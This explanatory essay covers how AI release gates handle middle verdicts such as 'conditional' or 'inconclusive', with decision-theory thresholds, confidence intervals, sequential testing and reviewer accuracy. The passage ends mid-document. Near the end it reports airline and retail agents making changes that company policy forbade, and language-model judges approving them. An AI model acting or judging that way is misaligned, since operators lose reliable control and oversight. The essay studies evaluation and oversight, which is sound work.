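# The middle verdict in AI release decisions: what happens to "warn", "review" and "conditional" outcomes

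## What a middle verdict is and why release gates have one

A release gate is a check whose result determines whether a developer may release an AI model, an AI agent or a new version of some software. An agent here is a language model with access to tools, so it can issue a refund or change a record as well as write text. The simplest gate has two outcomes, pass and block. Many of the gates that companies and researchers have published for AI also have a middle verdict, which is any outcome between pass and block. Middle verdicts have names such as "warn", "hold", "manual review", "conditional" or "inconclusive".

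Safety engineers had a middle category long before anyone tested language models. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), they distinguish risks that nothing can justify, risks low enough to accept, and risks in between, which the operator should reduce where reasonably practicable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places AI release decisions in this tradition. A developer who finds a risk unacceptable adds safeguards, reassesses the risk, and releases only once it is acceptable. ALARP's middle band therefore gives the operator work to do, whereas a middle verdict from an AI gate may come with only a request that somebody take a look.

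### What goes in and what comes out

Most gates rely on test results. In ordinary software these are fairly clear, because a test either passes or fails. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent has finished a new software feature and requests permission to put it live. A central service allows this only once it holds signed statements from the automated tests, code review and a security scan.

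Results for an AI system are messier, because the same system can give different answers to the same question and because another language model often does the grading. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses on clients' question-answering systems, which look up company documents and write answers from them. The gate first runs fixed checks on whether the system gave an answer, whether it found the right source and whether the answer contains a forbidden phrase. It then applies a set of rules to search for personal data, passwords and attempts to smuggle instructions into the system. Finally, a language model scores whether the answer is relevant and sticks to the documents. The gate returns "promote", "manual review", "block" or "not evaluable", and consultants look at every case that it does not promote.

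Scores are only part of the input to a release decision. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) combines an agent's behaviour under test with evidence about the information it works from, its compliance with applicable rules, and its governance, such as who owns it, who monitors it and how the team would roll it back. Bousetouane works for the company behind the tool he describes. Some findings, such as a critical safety failure, block release however high the average score is. Expert judgement carries more weight for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for automated tests that serve as proxies for a dangerous ability, attempts by human experts to draw that ability out, outside evaluations, and evidence about how well the safeguards work. The company then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all this evidence.

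How much evidence a release needs depends on how the agent will be used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "validated deployment", under which release criteria should match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the field it works in and the range of things it can do. A success rate that is high enough for an agent that drafts meeting notes may be far too low for one that approves loans.

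### A score of 46 out of 50

Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent on 50 safety scenarios, and the agent handles 46 of them correctly. The company releases agents that score at least 95% (the pass threshold, here 48 scenarios) and blocks those that score below 80% (the block threshold, here 40 scenarios). Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose the same thresholds in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, for agents in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. In their design, a score between the thresholds, such as this agent's 92%, gets the verdict "Conditional", and an operator with sufficient authority must review the agent before it goes live.

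Chance would decide many releases if the gate had a single limit at 95%, though such a gate would be simpler. If the 50 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, an agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% will get the 48 successes it needs to pass only about 54% of the time, and one whose true rate is 90% will still pass about 11% of the time. The two mistakes also differ in severity. In Zeloni and colleagues' business, an unnecessary review takes a consultant's time, while a worse version that is released causes an incident in live use, so they built their gate to err towards review and blocking.

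That is a decent reason to have a middle band. But the operator can't decide what to do with an agent in that band from the result alone, because 46 out of 50 can mean quite different things.

### Three situations under one label

A marginal result is precise enough to show that the system lies between the two thresholds. A score of 46 out of 50 is not that precise, but 460 out of 500 would be, because the standard 95% confidence interval then runs from about 89% to 94%, entirely inside the band. The company would learn very little from another thousand scenarios. Somebody has to judge whether an agent that passes 92% of scenarios is good enough for this job, which means reading the 40 failures, working out how much harm each would have done, and comparing the agent with whatever does the job today.

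The kind of failure can matter more than the number of failures. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in a trial that ran alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a UN sanctions list. Simulated tests later exposed a faulty rule that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is liable for a missed match under Vietnamese law, so a success rate above 90% would be no defence.

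An inconclusive result is too uncertain to show which side of a threshold the system is on. The company's actual result of 46 out of 50 is inconclusive because the same interval around it extends from about 81% to 97%, so the agent could deserve a clean pass or be barely above the block threshold. The right response is more testing. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) works through a similar case with a single threshold of 85%. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials gets "inconclusive". At the same 90% rate, 100 trials are still too few, and 200 are enough for a pass. Even an experienced reviewer cannot learn from the first 50 trials what the other 150 would show.

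Evidence can also be missing. Zeloni and colleagues warn against confusing "measured as bad" with "not measured". If the grading model returns garbled output, their gate sends the case to a person instead of scoring it zero, which would look exactly like a catastrophic failure. The sensible response is to repair the test and run it again.

The middle verdicts of Bhardwaj and of Tuan and Sanyal therefore mean different things. Bhardwaj's threshold test returns "inconclusive" only when there is too little evidence, and enough trials will resolve it unless the agent is exactly at the threshold. Tuan and Sanyal's verdict depends on the success rate alone. Both 46 successes out of 50 and 460 out of 500 are "Conditional", so the operator has to work out whether the agent needs a decision or more tests.

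A conditional release is one that the developer allows only with stated restrictions, safeguards or later work. Suppose that all four of the agent's failures involved refunds above $500. The company could block the agent from issuing such refunds, test it again and release it with that restriction enforced. Bousetouane's "Ready with caveats" band covers agents whose remaining issues require monitoring, restrictions or remediation. These conditions differ considerably in strength. A refund limit written into the payment system works from the first day. Monitoring catches a bad refund only after it has happened. Remediation is work that the team has yet to do, and the agent may be live before it is finished. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards call for a fresh assessment after a developer adds a safeguard. Without one, the company is only assuming that the restricted agent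 will not fail.

The gate that Zeloni and colleagues built can return "manual review" for different reasons. A single case may have failed a check that is serious but not serious enough to block release, or a single case may have produced no results. A separate comparison with the previous version can also lead to "manual review" if the new version is probably worse, but the probability is too low to block it. The gate attaches its reasons to every such outcome, so the consultant can tell what happened. Without those reasons, a reviewer would have to guess, and might approve an agent that needed another 150 trials.

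### Frequent gates and rare decisions

Automated release gates for agents and software run whenever a team changes something, and Bhardwaj mentions pipelines in which teams deploy code several times a day. If a team's gate runs 40 times a week and gives a middle verdict one time in ten, the team will see about 200 middle verdicts a year. The same few engineers will probably handle most of them.

The other setting is a lab's decision to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A large lab makes such decisions a few times a year. Much of the testing concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a lab's own rules require stronger safeguards. The evaluation group METR found them in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Unlike in the first setting, a high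 score is bad news, for example on a test of skill at cyberattacks, and the difficult case is a model that the lab cannot show to be below the threshold. The people who receive the verdict are also more senior. Under an earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision and had to share it with the board before going ahead.

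A lab may also have time to investigate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. This inconclusive result led to several more evaluations, and two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

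Much of what researchers know about how people respond to warnings comes from places where warnings are frequent, such as hospital wards and security teams. In that research, an override is a decision to go ahead despite a warning, which is not always a mistake because some warnings are wrong. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version of this among users of AI agents, called "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many permission requests click "approve" by reflex. Normalization of deviance is a slower process in which people come to accept a departure from a rule because nothing bad has followed.

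Findings about alarm fatigue should carry over fairly well to automated gates. An engineer who clears four middle verdicts a week, most of them harmless, is in a similar position to a nurse on a noisy ward. Both see repeated warnings, have little time for each, and learn that ignoring one usually has no consequences. Executives who consider two borderline models a year have not had the repetition that produces fatigue. If they approve a borderline model, the likelier causes are a launch date, a competitor's release or a disagreement about what the tests mean, and hospital studies are weak evidence about those. Normalization of deviance may still apply to executives, because it depends more on precedents than on volume. Two or three releases with the same exception and no visible harm might be enough to make the exception normal practice. For labs, their own record is better evidence than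 hospital studies, though it is short.

In both settings, a middle verdict should be judged by whether it changes what happens next. A single approval after a middle verdict proves little, since a careful review can find nothing wrong. But over many verdicts, somebody should sometimes run more tests, restrict the system, hold the release or turn it down. If systems nearly always go out in the form they would have had after a pass, the middle verdict is only delaying releases by a few days.

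## How the two thresholds are set

Every middle verdict takes up reviewers' time and delays the release, so a company needs a reason for putting the pass and block thresholds where it does. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out one kind of reason in 1957 for machines that read the characters on cheques. In a paper reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), Chow let the machine leave a character unidentified when the signal was too ambiguous, and he assigned a penalty to every outcome. The penalty is highest for a misreading, lower for leaving the character unidentified, and lowest for a correct reading. Some misreadings also carry a higher penalty than others, since taking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than taking it for a nine. For each character, the machine takes the action with the lowest expected penalty.

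When there are only two possible answers, Chow's rule becomes a pair of thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version in which both kinds of error carry the same penalty. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of that, the machine answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, "no" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. It doesn't need an exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes".

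In an AI release, the two errors are rarely equally harmful. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao later built a more general theory, called three-way decisions, that accounts for this difference. A decision-maker can accept, reject or defer. Each action has one loss if the case is good and another if it is bad, and those six losses determine both thresholds.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing an unsafe system costs a company 100, blocking a safe one costs 10 and a review costs 2. Only the ratios matter. Suppose also that correct decisions cost nothing and, for now, that reviewers always find out whether a system is safe. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the system is unsafe.

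Releasing the system has an expected loss of 100p, blocking it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), and reviewing it has a loss of 2. Release is therefore better than review when 100p < 2, or p < 0.02, and blocking is better than review when 10(1 − p) < 2, or p > 0.80. Systems with p between 0.02 and 0.80 should go to the reviewers.

Without reviewers, the company would release systems below a single limit of 10/110, or about 0.09, and block the rest. Most of this very wide band therefore covers systems that it would otherwise have blocked. At p = 0.5, half of the blocked systems would have been safe, so blocking costs 5 on average, while a review costs only 2. A more expensive review narrows the band. At a cost of 5, the band would run from 0.05 to 0.50, and at a cost above about 9.1 it would disappear.

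The cost of an unsafe release affects only the lower limit here. If that cost rose from 100 to 1,000, the company should release only when p is below 0.002, but it should still block only when p is above 0.80. A perfect reviewer never lets an unsafe system through, so the company can safely send even very doubtful systems to review.

### Reviewers who miss things

Real reviewers let some unsafe systems through. Suppose they stop a share c of the unsafe systems and pass all the safe ones. A review has an expected cost of 2 + 100p(1 − c), where the second term is the expected harm from the unsafe systems they miss. Comparing this with the costs of releasing and blocking gives new thresholds. The company should release when p is below 2/(100c) and block when p is above 8/(110 − 100c).

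| Share of unsafe systems that review stops (c) | Release below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

As reviewers miss more unsafe systems, the block threshold falls much faster than the release threshold rises. It halves when reviewers miss just one unsafe system in ten. So a company with mediocre reviewers should block many more systems outright, which is probably the opposite of what most teams would do with a doubtful case. If the company assumes its reviewers are perfect but they catch only half of unsafe systems, it will send a system with p = 0.5 to review at an expected loss of 27, compared with 5 for blocking it.

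The two thresholds meet at c = 0.22. Below that value, the company would do better to drop the middle band and use the single limit of 0.09. Reviewers who approve everything have a c of zero, so they only add 2 to the cost of each release.

A company can measure c by putting a few faulty agents into its human reviewers' queue. Tuan and Sanyal used a similar approach on automated tests. They planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong reporting limit or a missing regulation, and checked whether test suites from four methods would expose them. On average, the suites caught between 40% and 57% of the faults, depending on the method. Human reviewers may do better or worse.

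### Where the probability comes from

Chow's rule needs both the costs and the probability p, and a release team usually knows neither very well. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that designing a cost function for each problem may not be feasible. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says the probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probabilities are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and cases declined, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Researchers still treat the rule as the ideal, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), for example, takes it as the definition of optimal rejection.

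One way to avoid relying on the probabilities is to test pairs of thresholds on past cases and keep the pair with the lowest total loss. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* cites experiments where this beat Chow's rule on real data. It also describes a method that limits how many cases of each class the system may decline, which may suit a company that knows how many cases its reviewers can handle but can't quantify the harm of an unsafe release. Past cases are harder to learn from in release decisions, because a company will seldom find out that a system it blocked was safe, though it may eventually find out that one it released was unsafe.

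Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), offers a partial check on the probabilities. If they are right, the share of cases that the machine declines at each possible threshold is enough to calculate its error rate. This is useful because counting declined cases doesn't require the human inspection needed to find errors. If people find errors much more often than the calculation predicts, the probabilities are wrong. A release team could run the same check using its middle verdicts, if it had enough of them.

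Most gates produce a test score, which the team has to convert into a probability itself. For example, the customer-service agent handled 46 of 50 safety scenarios correctly. If the company considers an agent unsafe when its true success rate is below 90%, and thought every success rate equally likely before the test, that score leaves a probability of about 41% that the agent is unsafe. A score of 460 out of 500 would leave about 7%.

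With perfect reviewers, both results belong in the middle band. With reviewers who catch half of the unsafe systems, the band narrows to between 0.04 and 0.13, so the company should review the agent that scored 460 out of 500 and block the one that scored 46 out of 50, even though both scored 92%. Before blocking an agent on so little evidence, the company should consider running more tests. The starting assumption also matters, and a company whose earlier agents nearly all turned out safe could reasonably begin with a more favourable one.

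### How many trials a verdict needs

Bhardwaj avoids starting assumptions by using a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. The verdict is inconclusive if the threshold is inside the interval.

The interval in question is the Wilson interval. For an agent with an observed success rate r in n trials, its two ends are

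(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This is how 46 out of 50 comes to be inconclusive, at 81% to 97%, and 460 out of 500 marginal, at 89% to 94%.

The simpler textbook formula, r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable at the high scores typical of release gates. After 50 successes in 50 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the agent can never fail. The Wilson interval for the same result extends down to about 93%. Under Bhardwaj's rule, even a perfect score on 50 scenarios therefore cannot pass a 95% threshold, and an agent with no failures would need 73 scenarios to pass.

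The number of trials needed depends mostly on how close the agent's success rate r is to the threshold t. The interval excludes t once n reaches about z²t(1 − t)/(r − t)², so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of trials. With t = 0.95, an agent that succeeds 92% of the time needs about 200 trials to show that it is below the threshold. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time needs about 460 to show that it is above, and one that succeeds 96% of the time needs about 1,800.

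Tuan and Sanyal's gate uses only the raw score, so it would approve an agent with 48 successes out of 50, although the Wilson interval for that score runs from about 87% to 99%. Bhardwaj's gate requires stronger evidence, so an agent below the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. If an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a needless block, Bhardwaj's rule seems the better choice, but it's expensive. He estimates that a complex agent on a top model costs $5 to $15 per run, so testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a single check.

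### Stopping early

A team can save trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear enough. But it can't just recalculate the ordinary interval after every trial, because each check is another chance for a lucky streak to clear the threshold. The statistician Abraham Wald, whose decision theory Chow also used, solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents.

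The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time and that it succeeds at most 80% of the time. It keeps a running total of the evidence. A failure is twice as likely from an 80% agent as from a 90% agent, so each failure adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A success is slightly less likely from the 80% agent, so each success subtracts about 0.12. One failure therefore cancels out about six successes. The team stops and passes the agent when the total falls to −2.25, or stops and fails it when the total rises to 2.89. Those limits come from the error rates the team will tolerate, here a 5% chance of failing a 90% agent and a 10% chance of passing an 80% one. With these limits, an agent passes if its first 20 attempts all succeed and fails if its first five all fail.

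With these settings the test takes about 54 trials on average if the agent's true rate is either 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj's own example gives averages of 52 and 34, but the formulas beside it give about 54 for both.) A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates would need about 100. The saving is smallest for borderline agents, with an average of about 80 trials if the true rate is about 85%. In Bhardwaj's experiments, across five models and 7,605 trials, sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78%.

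Wald's test always ends in a pass or a fail if it runs long enough. It is inconclusive when the team runs out of money or time first. Bhardwaj's gate limits the number of trials per scenario, and he recommends a limit of 30 for a typical release pipeline. In the example above, an agent with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass within 30 trials only about 27% of the time. The test would still be undecided about 70% of the time, so most middle verdicts on this agent would be due to the trial limit.

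The gate compares a new version of the agent with the previous one. The new version fails if its success rate has dropped by an amount that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. It passes if there is no significant drop and the test was large enough to have had a good chance of finding one. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. The requirement on test size is useful because a very small test will rarely find a problem with any agent.

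The 90% requirement is hard to reconcile with a limit of 30 trials. Bhardwaj considers 30 adequate for detecting a drop of 15 percentage points or more. But by his own formula, a team that wants a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 75% needs about 106 trials of each version. With 30 of each, the chance is a little under half. Early stopping might halve the 106 on average, but 53 is still well over 30. A team that kept to both the limit and the 90% requirement would get an inconclusive verdict on nearly every version that did not fail.

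Bhardwaj's other answer to the cost problem is to learn more from each trial. A pass or fail gives one bit of information, but the record of a run also includes which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. AgentAssay condenses this into a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers and tests whether the new version's fingerprints differ from the old version's. In the experiments this detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass/fail testing detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily for the worse. An agent that started looking up the refund policy before answering would also have a new fingerprint, and somebody would still have to decide whether the change was acceptable.

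### Where published thresholds come from

The thresholds in published gates are rarely derived from costs. Tuan and Sanyal give 0.95 and 0.80 as the settings of their software platform but give no derivation. They call pass thresholds "engineering inputs" and say that an agent with more autonomy should face a higher threshold and more scenarios, though the company decides how much higher the threshold should be.

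In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) describes a gate that uses five measures to test an assistant that answers questions about marketing data. The gate promotes a version only if it reaches the target on all five. It rejects a version that falls below 70% of the target on any measure. Anything in between is a "hold" for the engineers to look at.

The targets are based mostly on the assistant's scores before the study. It normally completed 92% to 95% of tasks, so Maiorano set the target at 80% to leave a margin for new features. It normally cited sources in 88% to 95% of the answers that needed them, and he again chose 80%, adding that users expect a source for at least four claims in five. The limit on response time was 15 seconds because internal testers gave up after that. The 95% target for safety tests reflects "near-zero tolerance" for failures, with some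 room for borderline questions. For a medical system, he would raise it to at least 99%.

Thresholds like these are good for detecting that something has broken. If an assistant that normally completes 93% of tasks suddenly completes 78%, the engineers should find out why. But whoever decides on the release has to judge whether 80% is good enough for the assistant's users, and a normal score is little help with that.

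The justification for the lower line is weaker. Maiorano wants it to separate fundamental breakdowns from narrow misses, and he points to two early versions that cited sources in only 50% of the relevant answers. The gate rejected both, but would have promoted them without the measure for sources. That is a good argument for having the measure, but it does little to show where the line should be, because any line between 50% and 80% would have rejected the same two versions. For safety tests, the lower line is 70% of the target, or 66.5%, so a version that failed a third of its safety tests would get a hold, the same verdict as one that missed the target by one point.

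In the study, the gate promoted 36 of 38 test runs, rejected two and held none, so the runs provide no evidence on whether the middle band is in the right place.

Maiorano's *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) extends the gate to the same assistant's conversations with simulated users, each of whom has a goal such as comparing two headlines. The target is a 70% pass rate, lower than for single questions because longer conversations are harder. The gate rejects a version that scores below 60% and holds one that scores between 60% and 70%. Maiorano states the 60% threshold without deriving it.

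| Gate | Pass threshold | Block threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal, all scenarios | 95% | 80% | Platform settings |
| Maiorano, answers with sources | 80% | 56% | Normal scores and users' expectations; block line at 70% of target |
| Maiorano, safety tests | 95% | 66.5% | Low tolerance for failures; block line at 70% of target |
| Maiorano, simulated users | 70% | 60% | Difficulty of long conversations; block line stated only |

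The last of these bands is only 10 points wide, which is too narrow for the number of tests. In a run of 108 conversations, the assistant passed 70%, exactly the target. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 61% to 78%, so the assistant could deserve a clear pass or be barely above the block line. The intervals are wider for particular kinds of task. When the simulated user wanted the assistant to carry out an action, the assistant succeeded in 9 of 15 conversations (60%), with an interval from 36% to 80%.

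The response-time limit also rose, from 15 seconds in the first paper to a production limit of 25 seconds in the second. In the last few runs of the first study, the slowest 5% of answers took at least about 14 seconds. Maiorano raised the limit as the set of test questions grew, which may have been sensible, since he also notes that larger test sets inflate the measured times. But the limit was originally 15 seconds because people gave up waiting, and the size of the test set doesn't affect how long they will wait.

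### Many checks, one verdict

Gates usually combine several checks, and the combining rule can produce more middle verdicts than any single threshold. In Bhardwaj's design, the whole set fails if any check fails. If none fails but at least one is inconclusive, the set is inconclusive. It passes only if every check passes. Maiorano's gates work in much the same way.

Suppose that a good agent has a 5% chance of a middle verdict on each check and otherwise passes, and that the checks are independent. With five checks, 23% of good agents get at least one middle verdict, because the chance of passing all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. With 20 checks it is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%. Maiorano's second gate has 15 separate targets, nine for single questions and six for simulated conversations, which would give 54%. Real checks tend to go wrong together, so the true figures should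 be lower, but they would still be well above 5%.

Maiorano's first gate did not have this problem because its targets were far below the assistant's normal scores. The share of tasks completed never dropped below 91.5%, against a target of 80%. The drawback is that the assistant could get considerably worse and still pass.

The usual statistical correction for running many checks makes the middle band bigger. With 20 checks at the 5% level, at least one will probably show a significant drop by chance even if the new version is as good as the old. Bhardwaj therefore applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which no check can fail unless the one with the strongest evidence of a drop is significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. This reduces false failures, but it also makes a real drop harder to detect with the same number of trials, so more checks will have too few trials to support a pass.

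Retesting works better, as long as the team retests only the checks that were inconclusive. In the example with 20 checks, suppose a second round of trials settles 95% of the inconclusive results on good agents. The chance that a given check is still unsettled falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the share of good agents with a middle verdict falls from 64% to about 5%. The team has to combine the new trials with the old ones and use limits that allow for the second look, as Wald's do. If it discards the first round and keeps only the second, a bad agent gets a fresh chance to pass with each retest.

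## What release pipelines do with a warning

A release pipeline is the series of steps that takes a change from its developer to users. The gate combines checks into a verdict, the pipeline stops or continues, a person reviews the case and decides, and the company keeps some record. Researchers who publish AI release gates describe the early steps in detail but report very little about what reviewers do.

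### How a failed check becomes a verdict

Zeloni and colleagues give the most explicit rules. In their gate, a failed check in "observe" mode appears in the report but doesn't affect the verdict, one in "review" mode sends the case to a person, and one in "block" mode blocks the release. The team chooses each check's mode, but failures on a fixed list of critical checks, such as those for leaked personal data or missing source documents, block the release even if somebody has set them to "observe" by mistake. One blocked case blocks the whole version. If no case is blocked, the version still can't pass while any case needs review or has no results.

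The modes also let a team introduce a check gradually. Scores from a grading model start in review mode and may block releases only after the team has compared them with human labels from the client's own field on at least 100 cases. The team must repeat the comparison if it changes the grading model. This caution seems justified, because on 1,200 test answers a cheap grading model was only slightly better than chance at spotting answers that the documents did not support. It never returned a malformed score, and its explanations were plausible enough that a reviewer reading them would have had no reason to doubt them.

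The order in which a gate applies its checks can also change the verdict. Maiorano's first gate checks all five measures for a failure bad enough to reject the version, and only then checks for the smaller misses that lead to a hold. If it stopped at the first miss of any kind, a version with a slightly low task score could be held before the gate reached a safety score bad enough to reject it.

In his second paper, Maiorano changed the gate to reject a version only if fewer than 60% of its tests pass, and to hold any other version that falls short. The two versions that the first gate rejected for missing sources had completed every task, so the new gate would probably have held them. A hold can now mean that a version is slightly too slow or that a whole feature has stopped working, and the engineers have to work out which.

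### What happens if nobody acts

The designs differ most in what the pipeline does while it waits for a person.

| Gate | Middle verdict | Next step in the design | What the author measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal | Conditional | An authorized operator must approve | Nothing about approvals; the deployment gate is a proposal |
| Zeloni and colleagues | Manual review | A consultant reviews and decides | How often simulated versions go to review |
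| Bhardwaj | Inconclusive | Collect more evidence | Detection rates and testing costs |
| Bousetouane | Ready with caveats | Monitor, restrict or fix | 3 of 12 configurations, of which 2 failed a later test |
| Maiorano, first gate | Hold | Engineers investigate | 0 holds in 38 runs |
| Maiorano, single questions | Hold | Engineers investigate | 29 holds in 83 runs |
| Maiorano, simulated users | Hold | Engineers consult the report | 13 holds in 21 runs |

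Tuan and Sanyal propose the strictest rule, because a "Conditional" agent would stay out of live use if the operator did nothing. They want to build the gate into the infrastructure beneath the agent's software, so application code can't bypass it, and to enforce it only in live environments, so developers can still experiment.

But they give the operator no criteria for approving or refusing. None of the agents in their pilot reached the 95% pass threshold, so if the gate had been running, each would have needed an operator's approval or been rejected. Operators who never see a clean pass might well come to treat "Conditional" as the normal route to release.

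Other pipelines appear to continue by default after a warning. Bousetouane's sample configuration, for an agent that assesses creditworthiness, sets the pipeline to fail on "block", which suggests that an agent marked "Ready with caveats" would go through unless somebody stepped in. In Maiorano's later pipeline, stopping for anything other than "promote" is an optional setting, and the tests with simulated users only produce a report, so a release can go ahead even if nobody reads it.

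When Bhardwaj's gate returns an "inconclusive" verdict, an engineer can gather some of the extra evidence without paying for new trials. Bhardwaj shows that four of his six types of test can run on recordings of earlier runs.

### What followed the holds

Maiorano's two papers contain the only run-by-run record of a middle verdict among these gates. His first study covered more than 20 internal releases and produced no holds, so it doesn't show what happens after one. The gate rejected the first two runs. On the third, the assistant cited sources in all the relevant answers, and the gate promoted it.

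In the second study, the gate for single questions gave a hold in 29 of 83 runs (35%). Maiorano doesn't report what the engineers did after each hold, or whether they released any of the held versions.

The tests with simulated users are more informative because all 21 runs are listed, with 13 holds, seven rejections and one promotion. After a hold, the next run on the list was another hold ten times, a rejection three times and never a promotion. The only promotion came directly after a rejection.

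That promotion was the last of nine runs on the same day. Their pass rates ranged from 57% to 70% and averaged about 63%. With roughly 108 conversations per run, an unchanged agent would show about this much variation by chance. An agent with a true pass rate of 63% would reach the 70% target in about 7% of runs, so it would have a nearly even chance of reaching it at least once in nine. The team was fixing problems at the time, so the last version may have been better, but its pass rate is weak evidence of that.

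The engineers did use the test results, though, and the list of failures probably improved the assistant more than the verdict did. In one case, the tests showed that 40% of the assistant's answers were generic. The developers traced this to a fixed phrase in the code, and removing it cut the figure to 8%. Maiorano says that developers confirmed each type of failure by hand before fixing it, and that the team adds failed cases to its test questions.

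### How good the reviewers have to be

Zeloni and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how much a gate can depend on its reviewers. They compared a new version of a system with the old one, where the new version was truly five percentage points worse, the same, or five points better. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times. As a benchmark they used a simple rule that promotes the new version unless its measured score has dropped by more than three points. These are the results for the stricter of their two settings, with 100 test cases per version:

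| True change | Simple rule promotes | Gate promotes | Gate sends to review | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 38.4% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| No change | 76.6% | 70.0% | 25.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 points better | 97.7% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

The gate promotes fewer of the worse versions than the simple rule does, but it also sends 42.5% of them to reviewers. If a company switched from the simple rule to this gate and its reviewers approved everything, it would release about 72% of the worse versions, nearly twice as many as before.

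To match the simple rule, reviewers would have to stop 80% of the worse versions that reach them. For the other test sizes in the simulation, the figure is between 81% and 94%. In return, the company gets fewer needless blocks. The simple rule stops 23% of unchanged versions, whereas the gate blocks only 5% outright, and good reviewers could approve most of the rest.

Reviewers would also see mostly harmless versions. If one new version in ten is worse and the others are unchanged, only about 16% of reviews would be of a worse one. Zeloni and colleagues use their gate with real clients but don't report how often their consultants approve, reject or send back the versions they review.

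Bousetouane scored 12 combinations of model, instructions and field of work on one set of tests, then gave each a short exam with different tests. All six "Blocked" combinations failed the exam, all three "Ready" ones passed, and two of the three marked "Ready with caveats" failed. Three cases are far too few for a reliable failure rate, but the middle group was the only one with mixed results.

Two of those three agents had the same total score, 80 out of 100, but one passed the exam and the other failed. The one that failed scored only 52 for its behaviour in tests, but above 90 for its instructions, compliance and governance. The one that passed scored 96 for behaviour. A reviewer who saw only the totals would have had to guess, but the breakdown made the choice fairly easy. The trial didn't include the monitoring or restrictions that the verdict calls for, so it can't show whether they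 would have made the weaker agent safe.

### What reviewers can see

A reviewer may also look at different evidence from what the gate measures. Maiorano showed 60 test cases to two people without telling them the gate's results. They agreed with each other on 83% of cases but with the gate on only 67% and 63%. The gate had failed 20 of the cases, 16 of them because the answer took too long, and nobody can tell that from reading the answer. If engineers review a hold by reading the assistant's answers, they may clear a version whose problem doesn't show in the text.

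Reviewers can disagree even when they have the full record. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people separately judged 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change their bookings and orders. Both reviewers had the company policy and the complete transcript. They answered three questions about each conversation and disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the conversations. They agreed 65% of the time at first on whether the agent had complied with the policy, and 74% after they had met and settled on a narrower definition. An engineer clearing a hold between other tasks will probably be less consistent, so one person's approval is fairly weak evidence that a system is safe.

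Handing the review to a language model creates other problems. In 11 of the conversations, the human judges confirmed that the agent had made a change the policy did not allow. A small model acting as judge approved all 11, and the strongest model Im tried approved six. When the strongest model also had the policy document, it caught all 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A company using that model as its reviewer would make very different release decisions depending on whether it gave the model the policy.

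### Recording, correcting or blocking

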